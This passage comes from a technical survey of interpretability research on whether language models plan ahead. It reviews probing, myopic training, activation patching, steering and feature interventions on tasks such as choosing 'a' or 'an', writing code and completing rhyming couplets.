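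Ma and Rui used this test as a control for probes that look for rhymes, which a later section covers. The result suggests that models don't routinely keep a linear record of the tokens they will write eight steps later. The test can't rule out such a record in particular places, because it averages over every kind of token, and a plan might exist only where the text needs one. It also can't rule out a record that a linear probe would need more than 1,000 texts to find. Ma and Rui report a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which is probably too small because the roughly 21,000 tokens in the test set came from only 200 texts.

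### Why a hidden state would contain later tokens

Training rewards a model only for predicting the next token at each position, so it is not obvious why its hidden states should contain anything about later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations:

- **Pre-caching:** the model computes something now that only later tokens need.
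- **Breadcrumbs:** the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones.

Pre-caching is possible because of attention, the mechanism through which a layer draws on earlier positions. A hidden state at position i can affect the prediction at a later position j. During training, an error at j therefore produces a correction, or gradient, to the computation at i. Wu and colleagues removed these corrections, a procedure they call myopic training. If ℓⱼ is the error at position j and ∇ᵢ is the gradient for the model's weights as used at position i, then the two procedures follow

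ordinary gradient = Σ ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ, where the sum runs over all i and all j ≥ i

myopic gradient = Σ ∇ᵢ ℓᵢ, where the sum runs over all i

A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but it is never trained to make them useful for later tokens. The myopia gap is its extra error compared with an ordinary model, and it measures how much pre-caching (computing information early for later tokens) helps.

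Wu and colleagues first built a task that requires pre-caching. Each position has a random number x and a switch. The correct output is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions if it is on. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer model, so the model does better if it calculates one sine at each position in case a later position needs it.

| Chance that the switch is on | Ordinary training, error | Myopic training, error |
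|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.26, so the myopic models learned very little. The ordinary models learned to pre-cache even when the switch was on only 1 percent of the time and about 90 percent of the stored sines were never needed. Linear probes found sin(10x) in the states after the first layer. The probes could not have computed it from x, because x and sin(10x) have practically no linear relationship. Few probing experiments on real text can rule out that possibility as clearly.

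On real text the gap was small. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The cross-entropy was 3.28 nats with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 percent of the benefit of reading earlier positions, although its training did not reward pre-caching. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but did worse at later positions.

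Among the Pythia models tested, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap widened with size from the 70-million-parameter model upward. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small models, while pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. The Pythia runs started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of adjusting to a new procedure. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and we can't infer from the trend how much pre-caching larger models do.

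*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) adds another explanation. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at some positions may also appear at others where it doesn't help predict the next token. Myopic training doesn't prevent this, so the researchers combine it with separate weights for the positions before and after a chosen point. That way, training on the later text doesn't change the earlier weights.

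Pre-caching also differs from lookahead, because the stored sines are ingredients for a later calculation and don't represent a target. A representation of "accountant" that leads a model to write "an" is lookahead, but it helps predict the next token, so myopic training would still reward it. A small myopia gap is therefore compatible with lookahead when the planned word affects the next token. It is stronger evidence against plans that a model stores long before they affect its output.

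### Measuring the planning horizon

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, asked how far ahead a model's computation on a prefix is informative about later tokens, without training a probe. They trained small models from scratch on several tasks.

1. Collect the hidden states from all positions of a prefix, along with the last-layer state at each position the model writes afterward.
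2. Train a network to compress the prefix states into one of 256 codes, and another to compress each later state into one of 64 codes. The networks learn only to reconstruct the states from the codes.
3. Count how often each pair of codes occurs together, and calculate the mutual information from these counts.

Compression discards most of the detail, so the absolute values mean little. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided each value by the highest in the same experiment and compared only the shapes of the curves.

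On sequences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the first one the model wrote. A model more than twice as large, with over 300 million parameters, showed the same rapid decline.

In the path-finding tasks, the prompt listed the connections of a small random network, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. The path had two intermediate nodes in the short version and four in the long version. In the short version, the prefix states contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. In the long version, the amount of information stayed comparatively high across the path.

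Ustaomeroglu and colleagues think the models may have worked backward from the goal, as a person might. They also point out that the last node is less uncertain, and the design of the short task makes this a serious alternative explanation. Exactly two nodes are connected to the goal, node 2, and both are on correct paths. A program could therefore narrow the last intermediate node to two candidates just by finding the connections that include node 2. The start, however, has at least four neighbors, and two of the four main routes from it are dead ends.

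The accuracy of the answers is better evidence of some kind of lookahead. The model with ordinary training solved 92 percent of the short problems. A random choice among the four main routes would be right only half the time, and memorizing the networks would not help because each is generated at random. To choose the first node so reliably, the model has to take into account connections further along the route. It solved 60 percent of the long problems, while a model trained to predict several tokens at once solved 85 percent.

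The prefix states also contained information about correct paths that the model did not write. In the short task, the model with ordinary training had 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about a dead end. In the long task, the ratio was only 1.45.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tried ordinary probes on the grammar task. The probes predicted the next token well, but their accuracy on later tokens barely changed with distance and revealed little. They argue that a probe's score mixes the information in a state with the variability of the target. In a version of their example, X is a random whole number from 1 to 10, and we want to predict one of two targets from it.

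| Target | Information from X | Best accuracy with X | Best accuracy without X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 bits | 100% | 100% |
| X half the time, otherwise 0 | 1.66 bits | 50% | 50% |

X predicts the constant target with perfect accuracy even though it contains no information about it. Subtracting the frequency baseline corrects this but does not show the information X contains about the other target. Cross-entropy does show it, since uncertainty about that target falls from 2.66 bits without X to 1 bit with it. This criticism therefore applies more to raw accuracy than to probes in general.

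Mutual information can also be high because the text is predictable, even without planning. When a model counts by twos from random starting points, each number determines all the later ones, so mutual information is at its maximum at any distance. For this reason, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat it as a direct measure of planning.

### Does a model choose its animal in advance?

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) claims that the hidden states at the end of a prompt contain plans for the whole response. In one experiment, the prompt gave the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. When the story opened with a big car named Dependable, the model wrote that a chatty parrot appeared as the car was cruising down the highway.

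Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding and kept equal numbers of stories for each of a model's four most common animals, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. They left out responses that named the animal in the first two words. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the animal from a hidden state, and it clearly beat chance. Probes trained on one collection of stories also worked on another, and within each model family the larger models generally gave better results. Dong and colleagues called their results strong evidence that models plan part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt, though they left open whether the representations influence the text.

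The probes were compared with chance, not with a text-only predictor. An opening about a pond makes a duck or a frog more likely in any collection of stories, so a probe that detects the setting could succeed on both collections. With greedy decoding, random sampling doesn't limit how accurate a prediction can be, so a good enough text-only predictor could have been right every time.

The data also included hidden states from partway through the responses, some of them only a few tokens before the animal. The probes were accurate at the start of a response, less accurate in the middle and accurate again near the animal. Dong and colleagues suggest that models first outline a response and then concentrate on local wording. But the probes may have been less accurate in the middle because they were trained on fewer states from there.

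Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment using only the state at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, the F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer except the first. F1 combines how often the probe's predicted animal is correct with the share of real cases it finds, and chance is about 0.25. Two of the Qwen3 models scored near 0.6 and the others below 0.5. The test sets had only about 120 stories, but that is enough to confirm the probe works.

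But when they patched this position with the states from a second story's prompt, that story's animal appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases. The patch guaranteed that the next token matched the one the second prompt would have produced, and later tokens could also use the copied states.

In more than 70 percent of cases, the original animal didn't change. Even the few apparent transfers may not be genuine. If the patch merely disrupted the story, changing the animal to one of the other three at random in 30 percent of cases, the second story's animal would still appear 10 percent of the time.

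The patch replaced only one position, so its result may not count against Dong and colleagues. The model may also have represented the animal at earlier positions, such as those of the instruction that follows the story's opening, and later tokens could have read it from there. This is plausible because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that, in a small model trained on web text, positions well before the end of the prefix remained informative about the next token. Hanna and Ameisen also concede that if several features are relevant to the choice of animal, an experiment would have to change all of them to have a strong effect.

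However, the same result would occur without a plan. The words of the original opening were still in place, and the model could have used them to choose an animal when it needed one. To separate these explanations, we could replace the states at every position after the opening with those from the second story. If the second story's animal then appeared, the model must have stored information about it in the positions we replaced. If the original animal still appeared, the model was probably choosing it from the opening as it wrote. Replacing the opening's states as well would not separate the explanations, because the model would then be continuing the second story.

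Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the model chooses the words before the animal to fit it. In one of their stories, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, and many other animals could be small and curious. This is a good objection for the fox but a weaker one for the chatty parrot, since few other animals are known for talking. The model may have written "chatty" because it already represented a parrot, or "chatty" may have come first and made "parrot" the likeliest animal. A probe that predicts the parrot from the end of the prompt is compatible with both explanations. If the model represented the parrot first, changing that representation before the model writes the adjective should also make "chatty" less likely.

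## Changing a hidden state to test whether it is used

Probes only read hidden states. To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change a hidden state while the model is running and check whether the text changes. If the prompt and the decoding rule stay the same, any systematic difference between outputs with and without the change starts with the changed state. So if an early change makes the chosen target more common, the decoding rule alone can't explain the shift.

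A decoding rule can still magnify the shift that an intervention causes. Suppose a model behaves like the ten-step program, and an intervention lowers the probability of continuing the argument from 0.92 to 0.89 at every step. Under plain sampling, the share of texts that end in A falls from 43 to 31 percent. Under top-p at 0.9, it falls from 100 to 31 percent, because 0.89 is just below the threshold and top-p no longer removes the token that departs from the argument. It is therefore safest to measure the change in next-token probabilities before any decoding rule is applied.

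### Three ways to change a hidden state

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. To test for a plan to write "accountant", it could work as follows.

1. Run the model on "Someone who handles financial records is" and save the hidden state at "is" in one layer.
2. Run it on "Someone who heals sick pets is", and replace the hidden state at the same position and layer with the saved one.
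3. Let the model continue from there under the usual decoding rule.
4. Compare how often "accountant" appears with and without the replacement.

If "accountant" appears more often, the copied state contained something that made the word more likely. The experiment doesn't show what that was, because it replaced the whole state. In the last layers, the state at "is" contains the model's prediction of the next token, so a patch there could transfer "an" without transferring any plan.

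Steering adds a vector to the state. Like Zur and colleagues, Maar and colleagues use the difference between the averages for two sets of prompts, for example questions whose answer is "heart" and questions whose answer is "eye":

s = 1.5 × (average hidden state for "heart" − average hidden state for "eye")

They add s to the hidden state at a single position and layer. Averaging removes most of the variation between questions and keeps what separates the two sets, so s also includes any unintended differences between them.

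Feature interventions are more selective. Part of each layer is an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. A transcoder is another network, trained to imitate the MLP with a long list of features, most of which are zero at any given position. If h is the MLP's input, then

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

MLP output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here z contains the feature values, f is a simple nonlinear function, and W and b are weights and constants learned in training. Each column of W_dec is the vector that one feature contributes to the output. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most and the tokens its vector makes more likely.

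Adding W_dec(z′ − z) to the MLP's output changes the feature values from z to z′. If an "accountant" feature has the value 4, ablation sets it to 0, which subtracts four copies of the feature's decoder vector. Fivefold amplification sets it to 20, which adds sixteen copies, a disturbance four times as large.

### Controls

Any large enough change to a hidden state will alter the text. Several controls help show that a particular change altered the text because of what it represents.

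- The runs with and without the intervention should use the same decoding rule. If that rule is random, both need enough samples to show how much the text varies anyway.
- A random vector of the same length shows what mere disturbance does. This is a low bar, because in a space of 2,560 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction that matters. A vector for another word of the same kind is a stricter control, since steering toward "whale" should produce whales and not hearts.
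- The replacement state can come from irrelevant text. Ma and Rui patched in a vector of zeros, and separately a state from a sentence about warm weather. Both almost never produced the target that the real patch produced.
- The same intervention at a neighboring position should have less effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares two adjacent positions in Gemma 3. Interventions there disturbed the hidden states by similar amounts but had very different effects on the confidence that the model stated.
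- The text has to stay coherent. Hanna and Ameisen used a Claude model to judge this in one steering experiment. It agreed with their own labels on 80 of 100 texts, and most of its mistakes were failures to notice incoherence, so an automatic check can be too lenient.

### Two definitions that an experiment can test

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if the same internal representation meets both of their conditions, forward and backward planning. The target must also be at least two tokens ahead, because every model has to represent the next token.

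*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features much like a transcoder. Suppose the model is about to write token yₙ and will later write yₘ. A feature at an earlier position counts as planning if it passes two tests.

- **Future-token encoding:** projecting the feature's vector onto the vocabulary, using the model's own output weights, puts yₘ among the highest-scoring tokens.
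- **Precursor influence:** subtracting a multiple of that vector and regenerating the text changes yₙ, changes at least one token between yₙ and yₘ, and removes yₘ from the output.

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature encodes yₘ but influences the text only immediately before yₘ. They label a case "can't say" if yₘ already appears in the prompt, because the feature may just be tracking that earlier word, or if the subtraction turns the output into nonsense.

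Their definition applies to any finished text and doesn't need a matched pair of prompts. But any change in the intermediate tokens satisfies it, while backward planning requires tokens that suit the target. The target may also disappear only because the next token changed. If the model closes a bracket where it would have written a comma, everything that would have followed the comma is lost. Putting the comma back by hand while still subtracting the feature would show whether the feature also matters for the target itself.

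### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's main experiment uses 458 descriptions, 108 of professions and 350 of objects. The expected word takes "a" in 353 of them and "an" in 105. Each prompt begins with one completed example so that the model will continue with an article and a noun.

A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 percent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall for each article, which is how often the model predicts that article when it is the correct one. All the Qwen-3 models they tested had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The models differed in their recall for "an" and in how many planning features (features for the expected noun) were active on the items that needed "an".

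| Model size | Recall of "an" | Active planning features on "an" items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | 0 | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | Intermediate, rising with size | Many when the article was right, far fewer when it was wrong |
| 14B | Above 0.8 | Many in both cases |

Even the smaller models usually produced the expected noun when given the correct article, so not knowing the noun doesn't fully explain the failures. They seem to have been able to find "accountant" after "an", but not early enough to choose "an", although the article may also have helped them find the noun.

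Hanna and Ameisen located planning features automatically by searching those active at "is", the last word of the prompt. They counted a feature if it made the expected noun or the noun's beginning more likely, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. In a typical case in the 14B model, "accountant" features activated other features that promote "a" or "an", and these raised the probability of "an".

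When a model had chosen the right article, Hanna and Ameisen then set its planning features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. When a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on items that needed "a". They suggest that the features matter most when the model has to overcome its preference for the more common article.

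The baseline changed the same number of randomly chosen active features. Setting these to zero occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them by five didn't help. Because the baseline doesn't match the size of the resulting change, it is a weaker control than a vector of equal length. Still, it is hard to see why a general disturbance would favor the correct article.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the feature for "accountant" raises the probability of "an" directly, without any further computation. This could happen if the feature's vector happened to point partly in the direction that the output weights assign to "an". They changed the planning features while holding all the model's other features at their original values, which blocks indirect effects. Ablation then did less harm, and amplification lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised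 it. Most of the useful effect must therefore pass through other features.

These interventions measured the article but not the noun after it, so they mainly test backward planning. In a separate test, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the same features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The planned noun often appeared, which is evidence for forward planning, but "a" or "an" seldom came directly before it. The features could therefore promote a noun without the choice of article that prepared for it in the original task. The best evidence for forward planning and the best evidence for backward planning come from different experiments. Measuring both the article and the noun in the same texts would be a stronger test.

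*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* tests what a model's choice between "a" and "an" depends on. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers found a direction that separates words starting with a vowel sound from other words. This direction is in the token embeddings, the vectors with which a model starts its computation. The researchers trained a classifier only on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". It then correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", and made at most two errors in any model.

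The researchers next created 500 artificial tokens that differ from every real word, and varied only how far each one lay along this direction. They put each token at the end of a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." and asked the models for an English translation. After "I saw", the models shifted from "a" to "an" as the token moved toward the vowel side. The models could not have memorized the article for a word that doesn't exist, so the result shows that they apply a general rule about sound. It gives less evidence that they work out an unseen word in advance, because the artificial word was already in the prompt. By Nainani and colleagues' rule, this would be a "can't say" case.

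### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

A skeptic could say that a model treats "an accountant" as one word split into two tokens. Writing "an" would then start that word rather than prepare for a later one.

Hanna and Ameisen answer this objection with 360 short subtraction problems, in which the verb and the result of the subtraction are unlikely to form a stored unit. One example is "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which the model should continue with "is" if one animal remains and "are" otherwise. When the answer called for "is", the 0.6B and 1.7B models failed, the 4B model scored just below chance, and the 8B and larger models were always right. Features for the number 1 activated features that promote "is". Setting the planning features to zero made "is" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

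This answers the objection about stored phrases well, but another shortcut remains possible. A model could work out that the remainder is singular, choose "is", and only then settle on the number. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the 14B and 32B models often changed the number to fit it, while the smaller models still gave the correct number, even in phrases like "there are 1 dog".

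Maar and colleagues ran a small test of this shortcut on Gemma 3 27B. They asked questions whose answer was 1 or 3 and, at the question mark, steered the model toward the other answer.

| Direction of steering | Verb changed | Number changed to the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| From 1 to 3 | 52.8% | 0% |

When "is" was added without steering to the questions whose answer was 3, the model never continued with "1". So the verb alone could not explain why steering produced "1", and the vector must have carried some information about the number. In one question, about keys, steering produced "is" in 93 percent of samples and "1" in 58 percent.

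By contrast, steering in the opposite direction, from 1 to 3, often changed the verb to "are" but never produced "3", as we would expect if the vector mainly encoded the distinction between singular and plural. Each answer had only ten test questions, so a few questions may account for most of these averages.

Results in other languages are mixed. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 411 Spanish descriptions that call for "el" or "la", such as a description of a sea animal with eight tentacles ("el pulpo", the octopus). Recall of the less common "la" never passed 0.6, and changing the planning features had little effect. Few of these features were active, and the active ones often represented the noun in English, which lacks the grammatical gender needed to choose the article. Qwen-3's limited Spanish may explain this.

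Results were better in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "head" in "four head of cattle". The right measure word depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the planning features of one sentence and added those of another. In the most successful model, this produced the other sentence's measure word 52 percent of the time. Blocking indirect effects cut the success rate by about half, so some nouns seem to promote their measure words directly. The test used only ten sentences, chosen because the larger models already completed them well.

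### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the choice of article in a larger set of 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The set included both raw text predictors and instruction-tuned versions. They used pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale". For each noun, 13 questions supplied the averages for the steering vector and five others tested it. Each pair also had seven neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

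The prompts began with two solved examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane". Maar and colleagues tried steering at the last word of the question, the question mark and the line break after it, in each of the middle layers, and reported the best combination of position and layer. The best position was usually the last word, although the question mark worked best for the Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions. They always steered before the model began to write its answer.

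In all 23 models, steering toward a noun that takes "a" made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering toward a noun that takes "an" did the reverse. The target noun also became more common. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other produced that other noun only a fraction as often as questions that suggested it did. Steering worked better on neutral questions, especially in instruction-tuned models. Maar and colleagues suspect that strongly suggestive questions leave information about the answer at several positions, so that changing one position is not enough.

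Because every pair combined an "a" noun with an "an" noun, the average difference between them could include a preference for one article as well as information about the noun. The article might then change because of that preference rather than the planned answer. Steering between "eye" and "ear" would be a useful control, because the answer should change while the article stays the same. Hanna and Ameisen's method is less open to this objection, because they selected features for their connection to the noun. However, Maar and colleagues have results from several model families, which Hanna and Ameisen don't.

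The two papers also report different size thresholds, and much of the difference comes from what they measured. Maar and colleagues find implicit planning from 1 billion parameters upward, while Hanna and Ameisen find consistent success on their tasks only at 14 billion. A steering vector can shift how often a small model writes "an" even if the model rarely chooses it correctly on its own. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that amplifying planning features helped the 4B and 8B models, which often failed without it.

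### Planning in code

Articles and verbs come right before the words they depend on. Code has longer dependencies, since an early choice can commit a program to a particular method. Nainani and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, using the first 60 problems that the instruction-tuned version solved.

Checking every feature separately would be impractical, because 26 layers with 16,384 features each, over 100 tokens of text, give about 43 million combinations. Nainani and colleagues first kept the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations most responsible for the next token. They then discarded those that encoded no future token, grouped the rest by the token they encoded, and subtracted a whole group at once, typically about 50 features.

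In one problem, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Its program began with "digits.sort()". Just before the model wrote "digits", a group of features already promoted "sort", a word that did not appear in the prompt. When Nainani and colleagues subtracted these features, the program began with "max_num = 0" instead. The new program was readable, but it returned the largest single digit, which was the wrong answer.

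In another example, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. It had written "return sorted(marks" and was about to add a comma and an instruction containing "x[1]". Features for "1" were active before the comma. When these features were removed, the model closed the bracket and ended the function. This example passes both of the paper's tests, but the "1" could have disappeared simply because the model didn't write the comma.

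Nainani and colleagues labeled 13 of the 60 problems as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave neither label to the other 36. They report that the model switches between the two within a problem, sometimes from one token to the next. In the digits problem, for example, they labeled the step that led to "sort" as planning. At a later step, subtracting features for a minus sign produced a long run of quotation marks, so they labeled that step "can't say". A single label for a whole program can therefore hide different processes at different tokens.

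The base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only seven of the 13 planning problems. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves planning that the base model already does. The planning problems may also be harder, and the tuned model's perfect score follows from how the researchers chose the problems.

Nainani and colleagues' best evidence for this conclusion is a problem about tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The raw model had features for "2", which belongs in the correct formula, and for a minus sign, which led it to a wrong one. When they suppressed the minus-sign feature, the model wrote the correct formula. Simply damaging a hidden state is much more likely to break a program than to repair it.

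### Hidden states that the model never produces itself

An intervention can create a hidden state that no ordinary text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose that all natural states lie within a circle of radius r around zero, and that two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from zero, about 41 percent farther than the farthest natural state.

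Putting the model in an unusual hidden state is sometimes harmless. If W is the next set of weights and the intervention adds a vector v to the hidden state h, where Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the next step of the computation doesn't change. In other cases, the unusual state activates a pathway that ordinary text never uses. The model may then give the expected answer for a reason unrelated to how it normally works.

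In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could notice when an intervention succeeds through a pathway that is otherwise inactive. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond to interventions. Because Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, they knew which successful interventions had depended on them.

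The distance from a changed state to the nearest natural states did not identify the misleading interventions. On a task with "he" and "she", two distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine interventions were. An intervention can therefore stay close to natural states without working through the usual mechanism.

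A better check is to examine the layers after the intervention. Liu and Chen restricted neurons in those layers to the values they take when the unmodified model gives the same answer, and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This check scored 0.82 or higher when individual neurons had left their normal range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

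In GPT-2 and Pythia models without added pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In one test of subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did. That test used a method that searches for any direction producing the desired answer, and Liu and Chen deliberately prevented it from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The results are fairly reassuring about ordinary patching, but less so about methods that optimize an intervention for its effect.

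In the a/an experiment, the ablations are more informative than the amplifications about what the models normally do, because a feature value of zero is common in ordinary text, while five times the usual value may never occur. Amplification shows that a model can use a representation of "accountant" to produce "an". The fall in the probability of "an" after ablation is better evidence that the model does this without intervention.

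### What a failed intervention can miss

As with the animal-story patch, an intervention may fail because later tokens can still attend to unchanged positions that hold the information. In Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments, most models responded to a patch at the last word of a line but not at the line break after it, so testing only the line break would have missed the position these models use.

The failed Spanish interventions have a similar weakness. Hanna and Ameisen could change only the features that their transcoders had found, and a transcoder may miss some of what a model represents. A null result is strong evidence against lookahead only if the experiment changed every feature, at every position, that could have carried the target to later tokens.

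## Do models choose a rhyme before they write the line?

Researchers have tried most of these methods on rhyming couplets, pairs of lines whose last words rhyme. The first line determines where the second line's rhyming word must come and how it must sound, but not which word it will be. The same couplet could come from a model that plans, picking that word at the end of the first line and writing toward it, or from one that improvises, writing any sensible line and looking for a rhyme when the line is about to end.

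### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They prompted it with "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". With greedy decoding, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

They traced "rabbit" back through the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose features can contribute to the output of several layers instead of one. It had 30 million features. They expected to find improvisation, with features for the rhyme and for the meaning of the line combining at its end. Instead, an important group of features was already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line:

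1. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for the rhyming sound.
2. The sound features activated features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. At the end of the second line, the candidate features activated others that made "rabbit" the likely next token.

The "rabbit" features also influenced the words in between by activating features associated with comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison. For each intervention, they sampled the second line 500 times to estimate how often each final word appeared.

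In another test, the researchers applied the same intervention at one token at a time. It suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" from a different poem. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" gave "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme. "Verdant" and "lone white" suit the words that follow them, as backward planning predicts. Other lines that ended with the injected word led up to it less naturally, such as one about a bot named Claude "Who loved to chat like a rabbit".

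The suppression result is the best evidence about what Haiku normally does, because suppression removes features that were already active. The result also links the same features to both the final word and the words that lead up to it, so this couplet meets the definition of lookahead. It is less clear how often Haiku plans this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their transcoder may have missed some, or the model may sometimes choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

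### Improvising the same couplet

Given the same prompt, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues applied their two tests for planning at each step of the line. They found no group of features that encoded a later word and, when removed, changed both that word and the words before it.

Nainani and colleagues then examined the features behind "habit" by hand. Some responded to sounds such as "et", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Since a habit is a kind of compulsion, sound and theme together could favor "habit" once the line needed a final word. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at that last step. Their working hypothesis is that the model improvises.

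This is a reasonable reading of one poem, but their first test looks only for features that encode the later word itself, so it could miss a plan that specified just a sound. They also used sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of the model, which may not match the tuned version exactly.

### Finding the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets on a larger scale. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, which made it unlikely that the models had memorized the poems. Each Qwen-3 model then wrote a second line with greedy decoding, and the researchers used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the lines rhymed. The 14B model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, or 80 percent if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

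For "Fury burns where calm once stayed," the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". When Hanna and Ameisen traced final words like "laid" back through the larger models, they usually found the following process:

1. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning.
2. As the line approaches its end, features that respond to the last few words of a line of verse become active.
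3. These features direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the sound "-ayed" are active.
4. Features for that sound become active in the second line and eventually lead to "laid".

The interventions support this account. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the near-end features early in the second line, models above 0.6B rhymed more than two words too soon. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed these features, the same models rhymed less than 20 percent of the time on couplets they had completed correctly before. The lines remained fluent, so the intervention had not simply broken the models.

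Hanna and Ameisen next tried to change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added the features for another couplet's sound at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. This effect is fairly large, since these models rhyme only about 60 percent of the time without intervention.

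To test whether the steered line prepared for its new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered line and the original, then had the model fill it in while steering it toward the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after the steered line, but it did so about equally often after either line.

With steering switched off, the models completed the steered line with the *original* rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time, and the original line with that rhyme nearly 100 percent of the time. The second figure is inflated because Hanna and Ameisen included only couplets in which the model rhymed successfully, so it may overstate how much the original line had prepared for the rhyme.

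The test is also not very sensitive, because steering continued while the model filled in the last word. A strong push toward the new rhyme could hide a small contribution from the preceding words.

A few of the 14B model's couplets contained signs of planning over a shorter distance. For instance, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features in unrelated children's stories, they sometimes got phrases like "had a recurring dream", where "recurring" leads into "dream". Even with the 14B model, only about 10 percent of the outputs were coherent, contained the chosen word and had preceding words adapted to it.

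### Does steering change more than sampling does?

Steering toward a new rhyme also changed the words before it. To judge how large this change was, Hanna and Ameisen compared it with the effect of random sampling. They started from the line that each model wrote with greedy decoding, and counted how many tokens other versions shared with it before the first difference. The other versions were:

- a line sampled at temperature 1 without steering
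- a greedy line with steering
- a line sampled at temperature 1 with steering

If steering affected only the rhyme, the steered greedy line would match the original until its last word, and the two sampled lines would, on average, match the original for the same length.

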